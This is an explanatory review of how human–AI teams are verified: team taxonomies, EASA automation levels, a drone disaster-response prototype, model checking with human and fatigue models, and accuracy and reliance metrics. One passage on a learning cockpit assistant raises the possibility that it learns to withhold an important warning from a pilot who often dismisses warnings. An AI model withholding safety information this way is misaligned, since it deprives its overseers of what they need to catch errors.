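# Verifying human–AI teams: simulating joint performance and testing explanation features

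## What is a human–AI team, and what would it mean to verify one?

A human–AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined actions produce a single result. One example is a doctor reading an endoscopy video while software marks possible lesions. Another is a pilot steering an aircraft while a computer manages its speed. The result depends on the person as well as the AI, because the person may ignore a correct warning, accept a wrong one or take control too late. Testing the AI alone therefore does not show whether the team is safe or useful.

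The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research for military use, states that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' individual performances. Its committee expected a team to outperform its members working alone only if the human members can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in time. These conditions all concern the relation between person and machine, so scoring the machine alone cannot show whether a team meets them.

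Before engineers let people depend on a system, they verify that it meets its specification and validate that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. For example, the specification for a team that delivers food by drone after an earthquake might require every package to land within ten metres of an approved delivery point. Test flights can verify that. But if the approved points are in the wrong places, the team can meet its specification and still fail validation, because the food won't reach the people who need it.

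Joint performance is how well the team does the task. When the team does better than either the person or the AI would alone, researchers call this complementarity. An explanation feature is any part of an interface that shows why the AI gave an output or helps a person check it, such as a highlighted region of an image or a link to a source. A simulation runs a computer model of the team in which programs stand in for both the people and the machines. Some of these programs are human digital twins, which simulate the traits, knowledge and memory of a particular team member or type of member.

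### Advice and shared action

How to test a human–AI team depends heavily on who acts. If the AI only gives advice and a person decides and acts, a tester can compare each recommendation with the person's final answer. If the AI does part of the work itself, its actions change the situation the person faces next, and there may be no separate advice for the person to accept or reject.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its classification of AI systems on this difference. In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, Level 1 covers systems that support a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 2 systems can select and carry out actions themselves, while a person oversees them and can override them. Level 2 has two forms, cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the person achieve the person's own goal, and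 the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system share a goal and can reassign tasks as they work. In EASA's example of collaboration, the AI manages speed during a descent, using throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim.

An approver can list in advance who does what if the division of tasks is fixed, but must also check the possible handovers if it can change. EASA has since released a draft for comment (EASA, 2026) that adds a Level 3, advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

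Experiments tend to study advice-giving teams. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 studies from 53 experimental papers by how the team members depend on each other, whether they could swap roles, who leads, and how information flows between them. Five types had at least three studies each.

| Type | Members | Division of the work | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
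| AI assistant | one person, one AI | the AI goes first, usually with advice; the person makes the final decision | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | three or more | everyone works at once, in different roles | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | one person, one AI | back and forth under one leader, usually because neither can do everything alone | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | one person, one AI | both play the same role and share the lead | 4 |
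| Group equanimity | three or more | all play the same role and share the lead | 3 |

A team in which an AI suggests dog breeds for a person's photographs has almost nothing in common with one in which an AI and a person play the video game Rocket League together. Hughes and Habli conclude that findings are unlikely to transfer between such different types of team, which matters to anyone hoping to reuse existing evidence instead of collecting new evidence. They also point out that a safety analysis must start by defining its scope.

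Published reports often leave out details that readers would need to apply the findings elsewhere. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human–AI teaming in full and found only 20 that specified who could see the AI's output. This is a serious omission for verification, because a person who never sees an output has little chance of catching an error in it. The word "team" also didn't reliably indicate that several people worked together. It or a related term appeared in 14 of the 27 studies of one person with an AI, and in 20 of the 23 studies of groups of peers. Shi and colleagues compare two studies that both carry the label. In one, an endoscopist reviews videos with AI support. In the other, a simulated intensive-care team coordinates with an AI agent. Only the intensive-care study gives direct evidence about coordination among several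 clinicians.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI should be called a "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the metaphor may mislead users about what the machine can do, and prefers terms such as "supertool" that keep the person visibly in charge. The National Academies committee kept the metaphor because more capable machines need more coordination, and added that being on a team does not imply equal authority. Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition, requiring unique capabilities and a real teammate in the AI's place, would exclude 25 of their 54 studies. Verification can proceed without settling this dispute, because it needs to check the joint result that a doctor and a diagnostic tool, for example, produce whatever the tool is called.

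### A disaster-response team of people and drones

*Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, 2021) describes a team that combines advice with shared action. After a disaster, drones photograph the area, and people and image-recognition software label the photographs together. Other people identify the places that most need food, then work with planning software and a second group of drones to allocate the deliveries. The drones generate routes and revise them with their operators, who can take direct control of a drone when its route needs more precise flying.

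An error at any of these points can affect every later step. Suppose the software labels a flooded road as dry ground, and the volunteer checking the label, who has already checked four hundred images that night, agrees. The people choosing targets then see a convenient drop site on their map. The planning software assigns a drone to it, the route looks sound to the operator, and the package lands in the water. Everyone after the volunteer worked correctly with the information they had. Sometimes the information is false before it reaches the team. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, some people who sent reports to the crowdsourcing platform Ushahidi misstated the size or condition of their settlement to attract aid.

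Ramchurn and colleagues observe that a failure by any one person or machine could lose a food package or cause an accident, and that when they act jointly, it is hard to establish afterwards which of them failed. Provenance tracking is a partial remedy. Software records each piece of data and each decision along with its sources, so that an investigator can trace a bad delivery back to the bad label. In a large system that produces data every second, the record soon becomes too big to trace like this.

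The example is based on HAC-ER, a real prototype that Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues built and described in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (2016). HAC-ER combined public reports from the disaster area, drones with human operators, a planning agent that proposed tasks for responders on the ground, and a provenance record of the whole system. They designed it with responders from Rescue Global, a disaster-response organisation, and Hampshire Fire and Rescue, among others, and tested it with more than 100 users.

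Under the 2021 definition, people and machines form a trustworthy partnership when they can rely on each other, can organise themselves to use each other's strengths and offset each other's weaknesses, and are accountable for their actions. The definition usefully describes the whole team, but it is too general to serve as a specification. A tester would still need to know how often the members must be able to rely on each other, for which tasks, and in what weather.

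### Why tests of the separate parts fall short

Ordinary software testing requires the tester to know either the right answer for a given situation or all the states the system can reach. Route-planning software comes close to meeting this requirement, because a tester can work out the best route on a small map and compare it with the software's. A commander and a group of drones who adjust a plan together as a fire spreads fall far short of it, because there is no known right plan to compare theirs with and nobody can list every situation that may arise. Model checking, which proves properties of a system by going through its possible states, would arguably face infinitely many states and need an unrealistically exact model of human behaviour.

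People also tire, improvise, decide badly when they have too much to do, and depart from instructions for reasons on which the software has no data. In an early trial in the HAC-ER project, participants played responders in a mixed-reality disaster game, and a planning agent controlled which instructions they received. They did not always comply. The researchers traced this to factors on which the agent had no data, namely how tired the responders were, which tasks they preferred and which team-mates they wanted to work with. Testing the planning algorithm against its own model of the world would have missed this. The researchers redesigned the interface so that people could refine the agent's suggestions. Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings later reported that a team with a person mediating between the planner and the responders could outperform an all-human team.

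Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did under test. Some of this change comes from how the person and the system interact. A security guard who corrects an intruder-detection system may teach it to associate danger with a certain age, skin colour or style of dress. The system's alarms then confirm the guard's prejudice, and the guard's next corrections make the system more biased. EASA left this problem out of its 2024 guidance by covering only models that stay "frozen" from the time of approval. But even with a frozen model, the pilot keeps learning, and may come to trust the system more, or watch it less, than the pilots in the approval trials did.

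From these points Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings conclude that standard test protocols may give false confidence. At best, developers test an autonomous system without its people, or with assumed human responses, but the team as a whole can behave in ways that no member does alone, including failures that cascade from one member to the next. The argument is sound, but the parts still need their own tests. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which plainly need rigorous testing on their own. It argues that standalone evaluation answers a different question from team evaluation, and that it is a mistake to treat the standalone question as the only one.

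A single accuracy figure for the AI alone can create false confidence. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory imagines an operator who learns that her machine teammate is 90% accurate. Suppose the test set contained 900 images taken in clear air and 100 taken in fog, and the software got every clear image right and every foggy one wrong. The 90% figure would be correct for the test set but misleading in either kind of weather, because the operator could rely on the software completely in clear air and should switch it off in fog. In a week when half the images showed fog, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

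Now a person who also labels 90% of the images correctly when working alone joins the team. If the two made their errors independently, both would be wrong on 10% of 10% of the images, or 10 in 1,000. If the person also fails in fog, both are wrong on all 100 foggy images. Their separate test scores are the same in both cases, but the second team makes ten times as many errors that neither member can catch. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* accordingly proposes measuring, among other things, how stable a team's performance is across conditions.

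### Explanations, simulated behaviour and what-if questions

Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings wanted designers to have tools that interpret the dependencies within a team, simulate its behaviour efficiently and calculate how likely it is to fail. The tools would generate an explanation of the principles on which the team operates, meaning who depends on whom and what checks and balances exist. The explanation would also summarise how the team, or digital twins of it, behaved in simulation under various set-ups, as evidence of how likely failures are and what the team would do to limit them. Users could then ask what-if questions to explore what the team might do and why.

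For the food-delivery team, such an explanation might be that no drop site reaches the planning software until a person has confirmed the label, and that one volunteer does all the confirming at night. The summary might show (with invented figures) that the share of wrong drop sites rises from 1% to 6% when the number of images triples. An approver could ask what happens if a second volunteer joins, or if the radio link drops for ten minutes. The answers would inform decisions such as how many people to put on the night shift.

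The paper illustrates the same idea with a fictional mission. David, a relief worker, commands a swarm of 1,000 small drones over an Italian city after an earthquake. His colleague Tom drives out to inspect a supermarket and can ask the swarm for help. Minutes later, David's screen shows a fire in that area and the loss of a third of the drones there. David blames the fire. Tom radios that the site is clear, admits that he asked for scouting support, and denies that the losses are his fault. With the proposed tools, the swarm's software would have predicted where the request would send the drones and shown Tom the risk before he confirmed it. A provenance record would have let David trace afterwards which decision led to the losses.

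Some of the agenda lies outside engineering. It calls for methods of assigning responsibility after a failure, and for experts in law, regulation and public acceptance to take part in design and certification. Small firms might be unable to afford this, so the agenda also proposes automated tests and common standards to reduce the cost.

The paper set out a research agenda and reported no experiment. It did not build an explanation of this kind or test whether having one would help an approver judge a team more accurately. The HAC-ER trials do not fill this gap, because they examined how well the system and its components worked, not whether anyone could foresee their failures. The paper also criticises formal methods for assuming that someone can model human behaviour precisely, yet a simulated team needs a model of its people too. That model can be rougher, but it still has to get tiredness,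 improvisation and misplaced trust approximately right, and the paper does not specify how accurate it must be.

### The two jobs of an explanation

Explanations serve two different purposes in human–AI teams. They can help a user check a single answer. For example, a pathologist with perhaps a minute to spend may want to see which features of a tissue image led to the software's verdict. Explanations can also help an approver understand how the whole team behaves when its members disagree, when one of them stops responding, or when work arrives faster than people can handle it. The approver may have months, and needs to know about thousands of cases that have not happened yet.

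EASA makes a similar distinction. Its "operational" explainability is for flight crews and air traffic controllers, who need information at the right moment and in a form that suits the task. Its "development and post-operation" explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need far more detail about the system's inner workings. These categories concern the AI-based system, whereas Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings wanted an account that also covers the people. They noted in 2021 that most research on explanation dealt with machine learning models and very little with teams.

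EASA's summary of what each group needs lists building trust, anticipating what the AI will do and understanding its actions for end users, but it lists identifying errors only for developers and investigators. Yet in a team where the AI gives advice, the user is often the last person who can stop a wrong answer. An explanation that raises trust in both right and wrong answers makes the user less likely to stop the wrong ones.

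A case from Brookings shows why both jobs are necessary. A computer-vision system confuses two buildings and selects the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building also happens to contain enemy combatants. An operator who could see what the system had matched might have noticed the error before the strike. An approver who reads only the mission record sees a success, and may approve the system for use in a city, where the same error could lead to a strike on a school.

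## What can formal verification prove when a person is part of the system?

To learn about cases that have not happened yet, an approver can seek a proof as well as run tests. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precise specification. Engineers use it heavily on computer hardware, where tests cover only a small share of possible situations. To apply it to a human–AI team, they need a human model, which describes the person's behaviour in the same mathematical form as the machine's.

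### How model checking works

A model checker is a program that searches every state a modelled system can reach. A state is one combination of values for all the variables in the model, and a transition is a step from one state to another, such as a person pressing a button. The analyst writes down a property to check, often that some bad state never occurs. The program follows every transition from the starting state, then every transition from the states it has just reached, and so on until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. If it finds no violation, the property holds in the model, because the search has covered every reachable state.

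Suppose a model of the food-delivery team has only three variables: whether a map label is missing, suggested by the software, or confirmed by a volunteer; whether the planner has the drop site; and whether the radio link is up. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The property to check is that the planner never has a drop site whose label nobody has confirmed. If the planner reloads every label on file when the link returns, the search would find a three-step counterexample: the software suggests a label, the link drops, and the link returns. Testers would miss this fault if they never cut the link while a suggested label was still unconfirmed.

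Twelve states are easy to search, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Adding twenty variables would produce over 12 million states. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main practical limit on the method.

Human lapses and AI errors call for a probabilistic version, in which each transition has a probability and the program calculates how likely the system is to reach a bad state. In the simplest such model, a Markov chain, the chances of the next step depend only on the current state. A Markov decision process adds choices to which the analyst assigns no probability. The program can then calculate the highest and lowest chance of reaching a bad state across all ways of making those choices.

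### Ways to model the person

Some analyses leave the person out and check only whether the interface could mislead someone. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews such work alongside models that include people. In one example, Campos and Harrison checked whether an infusion pump displayed one of three messages when, and only when, medicine was flowing. The check failed because pressing a function key could replace the message while the pump was still running. This result identifies a risk, but it cannot establish that a nurse would be misled, because the model does not include a person.

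A task model adds the person's actions. It breaks a job into smaller activities, down to single actions, with conditions for when each one may start. Bolton and colleagues describe a model of a driver using cruise control on a road with merging traffic and a traffic light. The property was that the car never reaches the junction on red without stopping. The search found a way to break it:

1. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on cruise control.
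2. The driver accelerates to get ahead of a merging car, and stays at the higher speed.
3. The driver sees a red light and lifts a foot off the accelerator.
4. The car slows only to the cruise speed and carries on through the junction.

A competent driver might take any of these actions. The danger comes from their order, which is hard to foresee by inspecting the driver's task or the cruise control separately.

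Task models normally describe people doing a task correctly. To study mistakes, analysts can add specific errors by hand or have software generate them, up to a maximum number per run. Bolton and colleagues report that generated errors exposed problems in models of a radiation therapy machine and a pain-relief pump. But allowing more errors enlarges the search, and the method doesn't explain why a person would make them.

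Cognitive models are meant to explain why errors happen. They represent a person's goals, knowledge and rules for choosing actions, so that errors can follow from the rules. In a model of a cash machine, the user's main goal was to get cash and a secondary goal was to get the card back. The user could therefore take the cash, treat the job as finished and leave the card behind. Curzon and colleagues proved that a redesigned machine, which returns the card before dispensing the cash, does not have this problem. Cognitive models are harder to build than task models, and in 2013 no study had compared how well the two scaled. The review also found little or no work on deriving measures such as workload or trust from a formal analysis.

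### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Mode confusion occurs when an automated system is in a different mode from the one its operator believes it is in. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One captain received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and set that altitude. This armed the "capture" function, which stops the climb at the chosen height. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot began preparing to level off, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off and left nothing to limit the climb. The only sign was a small display window that had gone blank. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

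*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) modeled this incident with three variables. Two described the autopilot: its climb mode, which had four possible values, and whether the capture was armed. The third recorded whether the pilot believed the capture was on. Rushby assumed that a pilot would expect an armed capture to stay on until the aircraft reached the chosen altitude or the pilot switched it off. The property to be checked was that this belief always matched what the autopilot would do. Murφ, a state-exploration program, found the captain's sequence of events in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

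Rushby also used the program to test repairs. Leveson and Palmer, who had studied the incident by hand, had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. Murφ showed that under this change, a pilot who selected "altitude hold" during the climb would disarm the capture without expecting to. Rushby corrected that, but Murφ then produced another counterexample, in which a second press of the capture button during levelling-off disarmed the capture while the aircraft continued to level off. With the button disabled at that stage, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

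Rushby then made the pilot forgetful by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, and mismatches appeared in many places. To fix this, he added a light showing whether the capture was armed and assumed that the pilot checks it before every action. No action by the pilot then led to a surprise, but this result applies only to pilots who check the light as assumed.

Rushby described the method as refutation, a way to find flaws without proving that none exist. He made a plausible guess at what the pilot believed, and he did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot. The counterexample is still strong evidence of a design problem, since a real captain had experienced the same problem. The final check, which found no counterexample, is weaker evidence, because people's beliefs about a machine are often incomplete and unstable, and a pilot with a different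 belief might still be surprised.

Simulator trials use real pilots but cover few of the possible sequences. Computer simulations can run far more, but they also only sample behaviour and prove nothing about the cases they leave out. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the two methods to look for such surprises early in design.

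### Workload and fatigue

A person's condition can also be part of the state. Suppose an AI errs in 5% of tasks and an operator checks its work. When alert, the operator misses 10% of its errors, so an error gets through in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of tasks. When tired, the operator misses 40%, so an error gets through in 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of tasks. The operator starts alert, becomes tired with probability 2% after each task, and does not recover.

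If the operator were always alert, the chance of at least one missed error in 50 tasks would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If always tired, it would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The fatigue model needs three states: alert with no missed error so far, tired with no missed error so far, and at least one missed error. Let Aₙ and Tₙ be the probabilities of the alert and tired states after n tasks, with A₀ = 1 and T₀ = 0. Then:

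Aₙ₊₁ = 0.995 × 0.98 × Aₙ

Tₙ₊₁ = 0.98 × Tₙ + 0.995 × 0.02 × Aₙ

The 0.98 in the first line is the chance that the operator stays alert, and the 0.98 in the second is the chance that a tired operator completes a task without missing an error. After 50 tasks, A is about 0.283 and T is about 0.328. Their sum, 0.611, is the chance of no missed error, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. The same method works with other assumptions.

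| Assumption about the operator | Chance of at least one missed error in 50 tasks |
|---|---|
| Always alert | 22% |
| Tires with probability 2% after each task, but a break after 25 tasks restores full alertness | 33% |
| Tires with probability 2% after each task, no break | 39% |
| Tires with probability 5% after each task, no break | 50% |
| Always tired | 64% |

If the specification allowed a 25% chance of a missed error per shift, the team would pass with the always-alert operator and fail with any of the others. The AI and the quality of the mathematics are the same in every row, so the guarantee depends on the human model. An approver therefore needs evidence for the 2% as well as for the AI's 5%.

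Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, built a larger model of this kind. A surveillance drone flies most of its own route between six waypoints. At each waypoint, the operator steers a camera and orders another loop if the image is poor. At three of them, the operator also chooses the next road. Workload is low or high with equal probability. In the main example, the chance of a good image is 90% under low workload and 80% under high. After ten camera tasks, fatigue multiplies both chances by 0.7, to 63% and 56%.

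The drone's part of the model has 63 states, but adding the operator brings the total to about 60,000. This was well below the limit of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that could already handle up to 10 billion states. The researchers used PRISM to predict performance and to calculate the best flight plan for a given operator. On a mission to three waypoints, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered danger zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely took at least 1,040 time units.

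Changing how the operator tended to choose roads affected these results more than changing how quickly the operator tired. A developer could use a finding like this to decide which human behaviour to measure first. This one only illustrates the method, because Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and used fictional numbers chosen to follow trends in human factors research.

To rely less on such numbers, the researchers also built a second version that assigned no probabilities to the operator's choice of roads. They looked for a flight plan that would work whatever the operator chose, which meant treating the operator as an opponent in a game. This opponent could send the drone around the same loop forever, so the mission would never end. To rule this out, the researchers added a probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. Developers might estimate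 this probability from training records.

### Teams with learned or adaptive AI

The machines in these older studies followed fixed rules. Researchers have since applied formal methods to teams whose AI was trained on data or adapts to the person, although the proofs often do not cover the learning itself.

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that warns a pilot when a navigation sensor seems unreliable. The pilot agrees or disagrees, and the assistant learns which discrepancies this pilot wants to hear about. To verify the design, the researchers wrote a contract for each part of the team, including the pilot. Each contract states what that part assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Software then checked whether the contracts together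 satisfied the system's requirements.

When the researchers let the pilot ignore a warning, two requirements failed. One was that the pilot should respond. The other failure was more informative because it showed that two steps were enough to leave the aircraft using an unreliable sensor, even though a reliable one had been available. The contracts cover the messages that make learning possible, but not how the pilot's answers change later warnings. The analysis therefore cannot rule out that an assistant will learn to withhold an important warning if its pilot often dismisses them.

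Another approach represents a trained component by its error rates. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people within three metres. The robot pauses if its detection system detects someone approaching. The "normal" version of the system detects people 40% of the time when they are more than seven metres away and 70% of the time when they are three to seven metres away. The high-performance version detects them 99% of the time at both distances. PRISM calculates the chance that someone enters the danger zone while the robot is moving between rows.

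The person's behaviour in the model depends on how aware they are of the risk. An aware person enters the outer zone with probability 0.5, continues to the middle zone with probability 0.5, and then enters the danger zone with probability 0.3. Their chance of walking straight in is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5%, before taking the robot's reaction into account. The chance is 24.5% for a less aware person and 100% for someone determined to reach the robot. A developer can use the model to compare a better detector with better warnings, as long as these probabilities are realistic.

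Fixed error rates can also misrepresent the AI if its misses cluster in fog, as in the earlier image-labelling example. The modeller would then need to add visibility to the state and use a separate detection rate for fog.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used machine learning to build the human model. They started with a simulated driver based on ACT-R, a psychological theory of perception, memory and action implemented as a computer program. A learning algorithm repeatedly presented the simulated driver with one of four distances to the car ahead, measured in travel time, and recorded the response. This produced a finite model with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each distance in each state. A second program used this model to construct a controller that, depending on the danger, accepts the driver's acceleration,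 issues a hint or forces the car to brake.

The controller provably keeps the car behind the one in front if the driver behaves as the 13-state model does. Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge that the model can only approximate the simulated driver, which is too complex to learn exactly. They proposed testing the controller against the full simulated driver and using any failures to improve the model, but had not yet applied this process. The proof therefore covers only a finite model of a simulated driver, and the simulation itself approximates real people.

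Work on language models and other neural networks that produce a sequence one item at a time could eventually provide the AI's half of such a model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a way to turn a network's possible outputs into a finite Markov chain, dropping unlikely branches and putting a proven limit on the resulting error. This ties the model more closely to the actual AI than a single accuracy figure does. A proof about the whole team would still need a model of the person who reads the output.

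### Would a person need infinitely many states?

Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings objected in their 2021 research agenda that a model containing people would have infinitely many states and would need unrealistic precision about human behaviour. People do have infinitely many possible states, because tiredness and reaction time vary continuously, but so does an aircraft's altitude, and a model checker can work with groups of states. Rushby recorded only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude. Feng and colleagues stopped counting the operator's tasks at the fatigue threshold, because a counter that kept rising would have kept creating new states.

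Grouping states can come with a mathematical guarantee. Clocks can take any real value, so a system with deadlines has infinitely many states. In *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement*, Bryce, Musliner and colleagues (2026) divide the clock values into finitely many regions and calculate lower and upper limits on the probability of reaching a given outcome from each region. They prove that the true probability always lies between these limits, even if the search stops early. On one standard test problem, their method needed a search graph of 37 nodes, while the established method needed 86,380 abstract states. Their test problems contain no human model, but they show that having infinitely many states does not by itself rule out such a guarantee.

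A proof about a simplified model, or abstraction, applies to the real system only if someone can show how the two are related. In one especially useful case, the abstraction allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, so a proof that something bad never happens also holds for the real system. Rushby's model allowed the aircraft to reach its altitude before getting near it, which is impossible, but this extra behaviour could not hide a flaw. The same reasoning does not work for proofs that something good eventually happens, because extra behaviour can make them fail, as when the imagined drone operator kept the mission going forever.

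Engineers can sometimes prove that an abstraction covers every behaviour of a program because they have the program, but nobody has an equivalent description of a person. To avoid excluding anything a real person might do, an analyst could let the modelled person do anything at any time, but could then prove few useful guarantees. For example, no warning system can guarantee safety if the person may ignore every warning and the machine cannot act by itself. Restricting the modelled person makes stronger guarantees possible, but each restriction is a claim about real people that needs evidence. The objection about precision is therefore more serious than the one about infinity. As a compromise, Feng and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible behaviour instead of exact probabilities. A plan based on a wider range tolerates more kinds of operator, but the performance it can guarantee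 is lower.

The fatigue example can also use a range. If the analyst leaves open whether the operator tires after each task, the chance of at least one missed error lies between 22% and 63%. (The upper figure is slightly below 64% because the operator is still alert for the first task.) This range requires no estimate of how quickly people tire, but it still assumes that a tired operator catches 60% of the AI's errors. If the operator stops checking altogether, the chance of at least one missed error rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Searching every state of the model would not reveal this danger, because the model does not include an operator who has stopped checking.

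## How is the performance of a human–AI team measured?

Researchers give people and an AI tasks with known answers, and record what each gets right alone and what they get right together. They do this to find out whether real operators have stopped checking the AI's work, which a proof about a modelled operator cannot show.

### Three scores

A complete study reports three scores on the same tasks: the person's alone, the AI's alone and the team's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment, published before mid-2023, that measured all three. Participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so they would have scored four percentage points higher by accepting all its suggestions. The same researchers also tested people on photographs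 of birds, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the team did better than either the people or the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and call complementarity "synergy". Which of these matters depends on the options available. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital mainly needs to know whether the AI improves the doctor's work. A company that is free to automate a task needs to know whether the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone, because otherwise it could get better results by removing one of them. Complementarity became a common research goal after Bansal and colleagues used it to test explanations in 2021.

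### Catches and false overrides

Two rates can show how a team gains or loses, which the three scores do not. The catch rate, c, is the share of the AI's wrong answers for which the person ends with the right answer. The false-override rate, f, is the share of the AI's right answers for which the person ends with a wrong one.

Let a be the AI's accuracy. The AI is right in a share a of cases, and the person spoils a fraction f of those, which leaves a(1 − f). The AI is wrong in the other 1 − a, and the person rescues a fraction c of those. Therefore:

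Team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A person with a false-override rate of 5% wrongly overrides 45 of those, leaving 855 correct. If the person's catch rate is 40%, they also correct 40 of the AI's 100 errors, so the team gets 895 right, slightly fewer than the AI alone. With a catch rate of 60%, the team gets 915 right, more than the AI alone.

The team does better than the AI when the person rescues more answers than they spoil, so (1 − a)c must be greater than af. Rearranged, the condition is:

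c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It is 4 for an AI that is right 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. With the 99% AI, a person who catches 60% of its errors must spoil fewer than 1 in 165 of its right answers for the team to beat the AI alone. Even someone who catches every error must spoil fewer than 1 in 99.

As the AI improves, a person who keeps working in the same way can go from raising accuracy above the AI's own level to pulling it below that level. With c = 0.60 and f = 0.05, the person adds 1.5 points to the 90% AI. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the team's rises only to 94.65%, more than four points below the AI alone. In practice, people may override a better AI less often, which would reduce f, but they may also check it less carefully, which would reduce c.

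A person can still improve the team's performance by overriding the AI only in conditions where it is often wrong. The image-labelling software that failed only in fog was 90% accurate overall, which implies a break-even ratio of 9. But all its errors were in fog, where it labelled every image wrongly. Someone who overrides it only in fog therefore has a false-override rate of zero, and every error they catch improves the team's performance. Testers should calculate the catch rate and the false-override rate separately for each condition in which the AI's accuracy differs.

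The formula assumes that the AI's answer doesn't depend on the person. In a conversation it does, because a chatbot responds to what the person types. This matters in ChatBench and in an Oxford study of medical advice. When a pilot and an AI share the flying, testers may have to compare whole flights instead of scoring advice.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means recognizing whether the AI's advice is right or wrong and acting accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it, and found little agreement on how to do so. In 20 of them, participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The first answer, the advice, and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes.

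*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports how many times each outcome occurred in a 2023 study in which 12 radiologists read knee scans with advice from a simulated AI.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | everyone agreed | 947 |
| right | right | wrong | the person abandoned a shared right answer | 11 |
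| right | wrong | right | the person resisted wrong advice | 202 |
| right | wrong | wrong | the AI misled the person | 21 |
| wrong | right | right | the AI corrected the person | 46 |
| wrong | right | wrong | the person rejected a correction | 238 |
| wrong | wrong | right | the person found the right answer anyway | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | nobody caught the error | 82 |

The AI was wrong in 306 cases, and the radiologists ended with the right answer in 203 of them, a catch rate of 66%. The AI was right in 1,242 cases, and the radiologists ended with a wrong answer in 249 of them, a false-override rate of 20%.

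Two popular measures use only the cases in which one party was right and the other wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI gives a wrong one. The radiologists here kept 202 of 223, or 91%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI gives the right one. The radiologists corrected 46 of 284, or 16%.

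Researchers also disagree about how to count overreliance. Some count every case in which the AI and the final answer are both wrong, which gives 103 of the 306 cases, or 34%. Others leave out cases in which the person had already made the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer already matches the advice. Excluding these cases lowers overreliance to 21 of 223, or 9%. A figure of 34% in one paper and 9% in another could therefore describe identical behaviour.

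**Agreement.** The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final answers match the AI's, but this reveals little about whether they were right to agree. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the team scores 100% if the person rejects only incorrect advice, but 33.3% if they reject only correct advice. The switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as how often people adopt the AI's advice after initially disagreeing with it, has the same weakness unless researchers also record who was right.

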